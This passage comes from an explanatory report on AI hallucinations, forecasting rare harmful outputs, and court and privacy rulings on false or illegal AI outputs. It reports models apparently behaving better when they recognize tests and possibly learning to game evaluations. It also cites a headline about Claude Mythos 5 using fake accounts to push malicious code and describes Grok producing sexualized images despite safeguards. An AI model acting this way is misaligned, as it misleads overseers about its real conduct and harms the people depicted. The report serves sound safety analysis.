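C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate once-in-a-century floods from shorter records. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. In this invented example for Orrowby, the exponent falls by a third each time, from 6 to 4 to about 2.7.

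| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces the accusation | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

An engineer who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no accusation. But according to the forecast, a million prompts would probably include one that leads the model to defame Orrowby fairly often.

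Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, which included smaller test sets, it was that close 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a company false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

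Even if no single prompt is dangerous, small risks add up. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Predictions of this combined risk based on 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, so they missed other sentences with the same meaning. To count every harmful answer, engineers must generate many answers to each prompt, which takes far more computation. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its runs were correct 75% of the time.

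The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but checking this would be too expensive. They also assumed that the test prompts resemble the ones real users will send, which isn't true of attackers who adapt to the model. The method is therefore better at warning a company about a failure than at proving there won't be one. After release, a provider could also use it to track the highest probability of an accusation in live traffic, and might notice that the risk is rising before the model accuses anyone.

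### When the model recognizes the test

These calculations don't hold if the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do when it identified a situation as a possible test.

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of a provider's tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 600,000 of three million clean tests measure its ordinary behavior. The limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to five in a million, or up to 5,000 failures a day at a billion daily outputs. The provider doesn't know what share of tests the model recognizes, since a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

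This uncertainty makes good results hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognized the test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a similar doubt about the scores companies publish for their models' conduct, because it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests.

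A model that invents a conviction for Orrowby is probably not being deceptive, but one that has learned to be careful whenever a grader might check its facts would pass a test and still fail in use. Thousands of consecutive questions about obscure dentists look very much like a test. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from earlier real conversations, which would be harder for a model to recognize as tests and closer to what users ask.

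### Are some false answers mathematically unavoidable?

A company might reply that it can't promise its model will never produce false statements, because hallucination is inevitable. In one sense this is true of most language models. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which gives every possible text some probability must give some to false texts. But the company's argument depends on how large that probability has to be, because it could be so small that nobody would ever see the result, and providers can remove very unlikely tokens when they sample.

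Kalai and Vempala's main result gives a minimum for calibrated models. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) explains calibration with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain on certain days, it should rain on about 30% of them. In simplified form, the result is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration − small error terms

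The share of facts seen only once matters because it can be used to estimate how many further facts will be new, a method the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20 of the 100 birds someone has counted belong to species that appeared only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of dentists' birthdays, and 200 of them appear only once. About 20% of further statements would be missing from the training data, and so would about 20% of the birthdays that a calibrated model generates. Nothing in the training data shows which of these birthdays are right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each dentist, so nearly all of them are false.

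This applies only if the training statements are random draws from the same source as later ones, false statements vastly outnumber true ones among those the model hasn't seen, and the facts are arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* appeared in 1977, which a model could not work out from any rule. The result does not cover facts that follow from rules, such as the sum of two numbers. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the share of facts missing from its training data, so the minimum is close to the actual rate.

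A provider couldn't use the formula to calculate a rate for its own chatbot, because miscalibration depends on the true frequency of every fact, which nobody knows. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* also reports experiments in which the strength of the relationship changed considerably with the model and the data. The minimum is an average over many statements, so a model could reach it with wrong birthdays alone, without ever producing an accusation against Orrowby.

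In 2025, Kalai and colleagues generalized the result by relating writing a statement to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements are valid and half are random errors. They proved that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging, minus small corrections. If nothing in the data reveals Orrowby's birthday, the model can only guess whether a proposed date is right, so it misjudges about half of them. The lower bound on its error rate in writing is then about 100%, close to the share of dates that are wrong, 364 out of 365. The argument doesn't depend on next-token prediction, and it also covers models that reason or search the web.

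Despite both results, a model can still avoid giving a false answer when someone asks about Orrowby. Both limits depend on calibration, which here means reproducing the patterns of the training text, where people state birthdays and rarely write that they don't know them. A simple program that answered from a list of checked facts and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in this technical sense, because it would give no probability to facts missing from its list. Developers can train a model to behave more like that program, but it will then answer fewer questions.

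### How often do models guess?

If hallucination were a fixed property of the technology, the leading models should guess about equally often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often they guess using difficult factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" considers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it didn't know.

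In autumn 2026 the rates varied widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon and Opus 5.5 had almost the same score on the firm's overall index of ability, so a model can be among the best without guessing often.

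The next table gives the rates as results per 100 questions. The figures for Opus 5.5 are estimates from its test score, which is right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Argon rarely misleads anyone, but it leaves half of the questions unanswered. In an earlier version of the test, its share of correct answers was 13 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Part of that gap may come from declining questions it would have got right, and part from knowing less. Less guessing doesn't always lower accuracy, however. OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

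Companies therefore have a good deal of control over how often their models make things up, but they evidently can't reduce it to zero yet. If users asked a million questions about private individuals the models had no information about, and the rates stayed the same, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 590,000 false answers and Argon 40,000. The rates might well differ for such questions, since it may be easier or harder for a model to detect that it has no information about a particular dentist than to detect a gap in its knowledge of history.

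### An outside judgment on one company's evidence

Anthropic has tried to make a much more ambitious case than any provider would need for Orrowby. Its *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend, which is called misalignment. The report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and rates this risk as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition.

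Anthropic doesn't claim that its models have no such fault. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that the faults it knows about are unlikely to do much harm. Based on experience with earlier models, knowledge of its training and tests of the finished models, it also argues that a severe and pervasive fault is very unlikely to exist without its knowledge. It expects that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other faults.

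METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

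The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that another part of Anthropic's previous report, on the risks of automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

An argument that safeguards will keep the output from coming back also depends on those safeguards running. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risks after disclosing a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months.

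METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic would not help a provider in Orrowby's case, because even a weak model can write that a dentist "was convicted", whereas causing a catastrophe may take unusual skill.

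## What have courts done when a company said it could not prevent an output?

In 2026, Google argued in a Munich court that further machine learning had removed a false search summary, and xAI argued in an Amsterdam court that its image generator could no longer produce illegal pictures, though it also said nobody could guarantee this. Both courts ruled against the companies and issued injunctions, which are orders to stop doing something, but did not award damages. The rulings are interim, so the judges decided quickly on limited evidence, and a later court may disagree.

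### Two false summaries in Munich

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house, which has an online shop, and one of its subsidiaries. When a user typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". LG München I reproduces the AI Overviews (Google's summaries) that this search returned on January 20 and 26, 2026.

The first answer began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It claimed that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names to avoid being identified. The second also began with "Yes" but made some different accusations, including that customers received bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

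Both overviews cited an article in which a law firm warned about another company, but the article does not mention the publishers. Google's system had apparently attributed that company's misconduct to the publishers, much as the chatbot in the invented example attributes Adam Orrowby's conviction to Ada.

On February 2, the publishers' lawyers demanded by letter and email that Google stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10, the search still returned a text with similar main points. Google asked for more information on February 24. Later overviews no longer contained the accusations and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

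### Publisher or intermediary?

Google mainly argued that it had only passed on other people's information. The law treats such intermediaries more leniently than publishers, who are liable for their own statements. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' content is generally not liable for it until it learns that the content is illegal. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that search engines need to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation, a system called notice-and-takedown.

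Google argued that the publishers' complaint had not revealed an obvious violation, since Google couldn't know whether the publishers were connected to the other companies. It also pointed to negative customer reviews, including complaints that customers had paid for subscriptions they did not receive.

The court decided that the overviews were Google's own statements because they answered the question in new words, arranged the accusations under new headings, added advice and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It held Google responsible for the results because Google had chosen to offer the system and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court did not require that anyone at Google had intended or foreseen the particular sentences.

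They also explained why the 2018 decision did not protect Google. People need search engines to find things on the web, but they don't need AI summaries for that. A search engine operator usually can't investigate whether a stranger's page is true, whereas Google can compare its own summary with the pages it used. Notice-and-takedown would also have left the publishers without an effective remedy. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations, and Google would only have had to act on obvious violations.

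Notice-and-takedown also suits generated text badly for a technical reason. A web page has an address, so a search engine can identify and remove the link to it. An overview is generated only when someone searches, and the next one may make the same claim in other words. In the publishers' case, even if Google had deleted the January texts at once, the system could still have produced the one from February 10.

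### What the court expected Google to check

The judges asked whether Google could have detected the mistake by comparing the overview with its sources, not how the model had confused the companies. They concluded that Google could have done so without contacting any of the pages' authors. Google had failed to make this comparison even after the complaints.

The court left open whether a company's duty to check an AI summary begins only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained twice. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. It did not examine how many correct summaries an automatic source check would remove, so the ruling offers little guidance on how strict such a check should be.

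At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that under German press law, a newspaper is responsible for a false headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overviews also made complete statements, and the judges found no warning in them that the content might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link anyway.

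Most of the factual accusations were damaging, so Google had to show that they were probably true, and the anonymous complaints in customer reviews were not enough. Google also had not shown that it, or its AI, had checked the accusations at all. The publishers supplied a sworn statement from a trade association that the publishers had no connection to the other companies, and Google offered nothing substantial to rebut it.

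### Why the disappearance of the text was not enough

Finally, Google argued that a revision "through machine learning" had removed the text, so there was no risk of repetition. The court accepted that the January overviews were not currently appearing, but it still found a risk for two reasons.

One reason was specific to German law, under which courts normally presume that a violation may happen again unless the offender signs a binding promise to stop and to pay a penalty for any breach. Google had not signed one. The other reason was technical. Google itself said that the overviews varied, so the judges could not rule out that the algorithms would produce the same claims again. The variability that makes a model hard to control therefore counted against Google, because a changed answer did not prove a lasting fix.

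A company that signs the promise agrees to pay a penalty for a sentence it may be unable to prevent, but if it refuses to sign, the court will probably issue an injunction. Google would have had a stronger case with evidence of what it had changed and how often the claims appeared in tests afterward, but under the usual German rule even that might not have been enough without the promise.

The injunction covers the listed accusations and carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. If the court can't collect a fine, it can order Google's managers detained. These are maximum penalties, and the court would set the actual one in each case. The order is not restricted to Germany. The publishers lost on two points, including a claim about a debt collection agency that the judges did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs. Tech Times'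 *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that the company announced an appeal in June.

### Other German rulings

A Hamburg court treated a chatbot's post as its operator's own statement. In August 2025, Grok answered a user on X with a list of German organizations that it described as heavily dependent on government money. One association on the list denied receiving any. The court issued an interim injunction against the operator of Grok's account without an oral hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025). The operator had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on the facts.

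The Hamburg judges explained their decision in only a few sentences. They found that the operator had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on its account. They also found that users would not discount the statements just because an AI had written them, since Grok described its statements as based on facts. The case was technically simpler than the one in Munich because the post was still online at a fixed address, so the operator could delete it. However, the injunction also forbids repeating the claim.

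Claimants still have to prove that the output broke the law. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes a Frankfurt case from September 2025 in which the court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the overview at issue was not false.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected an interim application from a company in a perfume and cosmetics group, which had complained about AI-generated content about imitations of its scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). The company relied on trade mark and competition law, so the decision doesn't directly contradict the one in Munich. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the two decisions as part of an emerging debate about how far providers are responsible for generated answers.

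Responsibility may also depend on what the user did. In a copyright case, a Munich court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts, according to the Bavarian government's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). The court accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provokes an unlawful output, but it did not consider a plain question provocation. The publishers' case was similar because Google itself had suggested the word "scam". An appeal in the OpenAI case is listed at the higher regional court.

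### Grok's image editor in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, xAI argued that users had made the sexualized images at issue and that Grok was only their tool. Around December 29, 2025, Elon Musk had announced a feature that let people on X use Grok to edit any image posted there. Many used it to undress people in photographs. Amsterdam District Court (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The nonprofit extrapolated both figures from a sample.

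xAI and X responded with a series of restrictions:

- On about January 4, xAI strengthened its filters against requests for sexual images of children.
- On about January 9, the companies limited image generation on X to paying users.
- On January 14, X announced measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Two days later, The Guardian reported that it could still make such videos and post them on X.
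- By January 20, according to the companies, they had introduced stricter safeguards for real people worldwide.

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, was not satisfied and demanded on February 4 that the companies stop. It received no answer at first, and sued. The European Commission had opened an investigation on January 26, but according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, Offlimits went to court because it considered regulators too slow to keep up with the harm.

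In their March 6 reply, the companies categorically denied that Grok still allowed such images. When the two sides met on March 9, Offlimits reported that its tests had still produced them. The companies' lawyers asked for the account, prompts and results so that they could investigate, and repeated the denial in writing. That same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a sexualized video. Grok did not check whether he had consented.

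### "Impossible" and "no guarantee"

xAI made two claims that the judge found inconsistent. It argued that its safeguards made it impossible to generate sexual images of children with Grok, and also that a 100% guarantee was technically impossible. The second claim is much easier to defend, since clean tests can never prove a failure rate of zero. But a company that makes this argument has conceded that the output can return, which is what Offlimits needed to show to obtain an injunction.

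The companies also reported that Grok on X had refused Offlimits' prompts when they repeated them, but the judge still had doubts. A refusal is weak evidence, since results vary between attempts and the companies could have changed a filter in the meantime. One successful video proves the output was possible that day. The judge also noticed that the companies described the January safeguards as applying to Grok on X and on its website, but apparently not to the separate Grok app.

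The companies had not tested prompts that specified a child's age because the law forbids making the images that could result, even to measure how often safeguards fail. The judge considered the lack of testing inconsistent with their certainty that such images were impossible. A company might be able to test its filter on written requests with image generation switched off, but that would cover only one part of the system. If it can't test the whole system, it can describe its precautions but shouldn't claim that they always work.

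The judge rejected the argument that users were responsible, reasoning that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore in the right position to prevent illegal images, whether or not it was also liable for them. The judge called xAI an "internet intermediary", the status Google had wanted in Munich, but that status did not prevent an injunction. The Munich judges likewise noted that the Digital Services Act leaves courts free to order an intermediary to end or prevent a violation.

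xAI may no longer generate or distribute images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, or produce images there that count as child pornography under Dutch law. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks these rules, though the order is narrower for X's American company than for its Irish one. Each company must also explain in writing how it has complied.

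Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it violates the interim order, up to €10 million. The judge remarked that the companies would pay nothing if the images were as impossible to generate as they claimed. According to Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, the judge found that inadequate safeguards contributed to illegal behavior online. The order took effect immediately, so an appeal would not automatically suspend it.

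The ban mentions only Dutch residents, but in practice it may reach beyond the Netherlands. The foundation Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI can no longer offer the function anywhere, because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live. A photograph rarely shows where someone lives, so xAI would struggle to protect Dutch residents without blocking such edits for everyone.

Other cases raise the same dispute over responsibility. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. xAI was also facing lawsuits that blamed the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Later that month, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

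### Cases that turned on reasonable care

In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in the US state of Georgia. In May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the court ruled for the company without a trial, and the company's precautions mattered a great deal in the case.

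The judge gave several independent reasons. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the document he had linked, and OpenAI warned users generally about errors, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the accusation as fact. OpenAI had presented evidence of its work to reduce errors, and Walters had not shown that it was negligent or identified a reasonable precaution it had failed to take. He argued that a careful company would not release a system it knew could invent accusations, but the judge considered this an attempt to impose liability without fault. Walters had suffered no financial harm, and the journalist had never published the accusation.

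The outcome differed from the one in Munich partly because the law is different. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* in 1974, the US Supreme Court has barred states from imposing defamation liability without fault, at least on matters of public concern. American courts are also very reluctant to ban speech before a trial. The facts differed too, because the journalist saw warnings during his conversation and could compare the answer with the real lawsuit, whereas the Munich judges found no warning in Google's overviews. A warning might therefore carry more weight in a German case if it appeared next to the accusation, though the accusation would still be false.

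In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google later that year over false accusations by its chatbots. Unlike the journalist in Georgia, a customer who reads a false overview about a local business may have no reason to doubt it, and the business may be able to show that it lost money.

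The Hangzhou Internet Court in China also examined whether a provider had taken reasonable care. A user had asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot generated a reply defending the information and offering him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the provider for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise for the company. It treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. The provider had warned users about errors and used retrieval to make answers more accurate, and the court considered these steps reasonable. The user had also failed to prove that the mistake caused him a loss.

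### Did the courts ask about reasonable care?

| Case | Stage | Did the court require a lack of reasonable care? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, Google | Interim, appeal announced | No. It asked whether the statements were Google's own, unlawful and likely to recur. | Injunction |
| Hamburg, Grok | Interim, no oral hearing | No. It asked whether the operator had adopted a false statement. | Injunction |
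| Amsterdam, xAI and X | Interim | Not for the injunction, though the judge examined whether the safeguards worked. | Injunction with daily penalties |
| Georgia, OpenAI | Decided without a trial | Yes | OpenAI won |
| Hangzhou, chatbot provider | Final | Yes | Provider won |

Of these five cases, the companies lost the three in which the claimant asked for an order to stop and won the two in which the claimant asked for money. The type of remedy probably explains much of the difference, but other explanations are possible. The injunctions all came from Europe and the claims for money came from elsewhere, and the claimants who lost had proven little or no damage.

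The European courts considered precautions, but neither treated reasonable precautions as a complete defense. The Munich judges criticized Google for not comparing the overviews with their sources. The possibility of such a check mainly helped to show why Google should not have a search engine's privileges. The Amsterdam judge wrote that the companies were plausibly contributing to harm "unlawfully and culpably", and used the failed safeguards mainly as evidence that the harm was likely to continue.

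### Why an injunction does not require fault

Damages compensate someone for a past injury, so in many legal systems they depend on whether the defendant deserves to pay. An injunction is meant to prevent future injury, so whether the defendant was careless matters less than whether the injury is unlawful and the defendant can stop it.

This rule began in German property law. If water from one apartment leaks into the one below, the downstairs neighbor can demand that it stop, even if the pipe was new and nobody could have foreseen the leak. To recover the cost of a ruined carpet, the neighbor would normally have to show that someone was negligent. Courts apply the same distinction to reputations. LG München I states that anyone who causes such an interference can face an injunction regardless of fault. This clause is missing from the English translation, Munich Regional Court I (2026), so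 readers who rely on it could miss that the judges did not decide that Google had been negligent.

Suppose Ada Orrowby sued the chatbot's provider in Munich for both an injunction and damages. For the injunction, she would have to show that the chatbot had falsely called her a fraudster and might do so again. Filters and retraining would help the provider here only if they removed that risk. For damages, she would also have to show that the provider had been careless, and evidence of good precautions could defeat that claim.

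Her case would differ from the publishers' if the chatbot had answered without linking to any pages, because the provider could not have made the comparison that the Munich judges expected of Google. But the provider would also find it harder to argue that it had merely passed on someone else's words, so the judges' reasoning on authorship would probably apply to a chatbot at least as strongly as to a search summary.

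### What happens if the output returns anyway?

Fault can matter again when a company breaks an injunction. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treats the fine for a breach as a punishment, so courts may impose it only on someone who was at fault. Google could therefore defend itself by showing that it had done everything that could reasonably be expected and that the false claim had appeared anyway. Under Dutch law, a court can cancel, suspend or reduce a daily penalty if compliance turns out to be impossible.

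Neither rule helps a company much if it could comply by switching off a feature. Google can stop showing AI Overviews for searches about the two publishers, and xAI can refuse all requests to undress real people. Companies that say they can't prevent an output often mean that they can't prevent it while keeping the feature as it is. The Munich judges did not consider this a strong objection, since users can search without the summaries. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it gave the court no evidence.

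Narrower orders are also easier to comply with. The Munich injunction concerns only certain claims about two companies. If Orrowby won a similar order, the provider would have only about a 1% chance of breaking it in a given year, assuming users asked about her 10,000 times a year and one answer in a million contained the accusation. The provider could accept that risk even though it couldn't guarantee compliance.

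The Amsterdam order protects everyone in the Netherlands and applies to every way of asking for the forbidden images. Suppose users tried to undress Dutch residents 1,000 times a day and the filter stopped 99.9% of the attempts. On average, one image a day would get through, with at least one on 63% of days. At €100,000 for each of those days, a company would reach the €10 million cap in a little over five months. For a 99% chance of getting through a day without a violation, the filter could miss no more than about one attempt in 100,000.

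## Which legal duties ask for more than the technology can deliver?

The courts in Munich and Amsterdam banned particular outputs after someone complained, whereas statutes impose duties in advance, often covering every person or every answer. Legislators wrote some of these statutes with databases in mind. If a clinic's database has the wrong birth year for Ada Orrowby, a clerk can correct or delete her record, but a language model has no such record to change.

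### Two complaints about invented facts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs information about identifiable people. Four of its articles matter most for false outputs:

- Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.
- Article 15 lets people obtain the data a company processes about them, along with any available information about where it came from.
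- Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected.
- Article 17 gives them a right to have data erased in certain cases, for instance if the company processed it unlawfully.

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organization noyb tried to enforce these rights against OpenAI. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block data on prompts containing his name only by blocking everything about him. Schrems also asked what data the company held about him, but OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data, its sources or its recipients.

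OpenAI argued in its defense that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, answered that a system which can't produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals. She also argued that a company can clearly keep records of its training data, which is an easier demand to meet than accuracy.

The second complaint is much closer to Orrowby's. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. noyb (2025) points out that some details were true, since Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. He complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

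On March 20, 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine. OpenAI can delete a stored conversation, but this leaves the weights that produced it unchanged. Fine-tuning would change the weights, though research on model editing suggests that a correction for one person may not carry over to other wordings or languages. noyb conceded that ChatGPT had since gained web search, which might make the accusation less likely to return.

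According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb was concerned that the false information might still be in the training data. It was probably never there, because ChatGPT seems to have made the story up. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen suggests that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented Holmen's invented conviction as news, so his complaint looks strong on that test.

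### What compliance would take

The most detailed account of what OpenAI can do about such requests is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (May 2026). It reports the findings of four privacy offices that investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under Canadian laws with similar duties.

To guarantee accuracy, a company would need software that detects every false statement about a person before the user reads it. Checking sources and training models to answer "I don't know" can prevent many such statements, but not all. The Canadian offices applied a lower standard, because their laws require only that information be accurate enough for its purpose. OpenAI still failed to meet that standard. It had tested its models' accuracy in subjects such as mathematics and history, but had never tested the general accuracy of their output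 about people. It has since introduced tests for GPT-5 that include factual questions about people.

When someone requests access to their data, a company can search its training data for their name, but it may not be able to tell whom the name refers to. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that it hands over training data only if it can verify that the data relates uniquely to the person asking. Otherwise, it only confirms whether the name appears. This caution is reasonable because a search can return someone else's personal data. In the invented example, a search for "Orrowby" would return 40 reports about Adam Orrowby's fraud conviction, and Ada has no right to Adam's personal data. The offices acknowledged the difficulty but decided that OpenAI was not doing enough, given how much personal information it had collected.

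Finding the source of a particular false statement is even harder. Data attribution can find copied text, but an invented claim may not come from any single document. Article 15 covers only "available" information about sources, so a company could argue that it has none. It could not use that argument to withhold a list of the websites it collected data from.

OpenAI handles corrections mostly by controlling what users see. If it can verify the person's identity and the error but can't correct the answer, it adds the personal information to a blocklist. It can also prompt the model to search the web when someone asks about that person, so that current pages outweigh what the model learned in training. This might work well for Orrowby when the search runs and finds her practice's website.

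The company has also built a tool that blocks a single detail about a public figure and leaves the rest available, which it had told Schrems it could not do. The tool as described covers only public figures, and blocking a false birthday still doesn't make the model produce the correct one.

The duty to erase personal information from a trained model is the furthest beyond current methods. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that "untraining" a model to remove one person's information is not currently feasible, because training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights and the model contains no stored copies to delete. The company instead blocks the information in outputs and filters it out of future training runs. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to act on a request, or three in complex cases. Retraining a large model for each request within that time would be impractical, but a company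 can collect the requests and apply them to its next model.

European authorities have disagreed about whether the model itself must change. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs. If so, an effective output block could satisfy much of Article 17. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, decided later that year that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must examine each case. On that view, a person might be able to demand changes to the weights of some models but not others.

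### What the regulators decided

The Canadian offices agreed on many of the facts but reached different conclusions. The federal office considered its concerns conditionally resolved because OpenAI had retired the older models, begun masking names and other personal details in its training data, and promised further measures. Alberta and British Columbia have stricter consent rules, and their regulators found that OpenAI had not obtained "and cannot obtain" consent for the personal data it collected from the web. Quebec's regulator also considered consent unresolved.

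In their finding, the Alberta and British Columbia offices came close to declaring a legal duty impossible to fulfill. No company could ask everyone mentioned on the web for permission. The two offices joined in the other offices' recommendations and are monitoring whether OpenAI carries them out, but they did not order it to withdraw ChatGPT. OpenAI can therefore keep operating while it reduces the harm, but it has no assurance that its models are lawful.

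In Europe, neither of noyb's complaints has led to a decision. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement over Schrems's birthday, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that OpenAI answered his access request in June 2024, though noyb considered the answer incomplete. The case then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. In noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, it was still pending in October 2026, almost two and a half years after the complaint. Holmen's case also went to the Irish authority, and noyb listed it as pending in November, with no log entry since June 2025.

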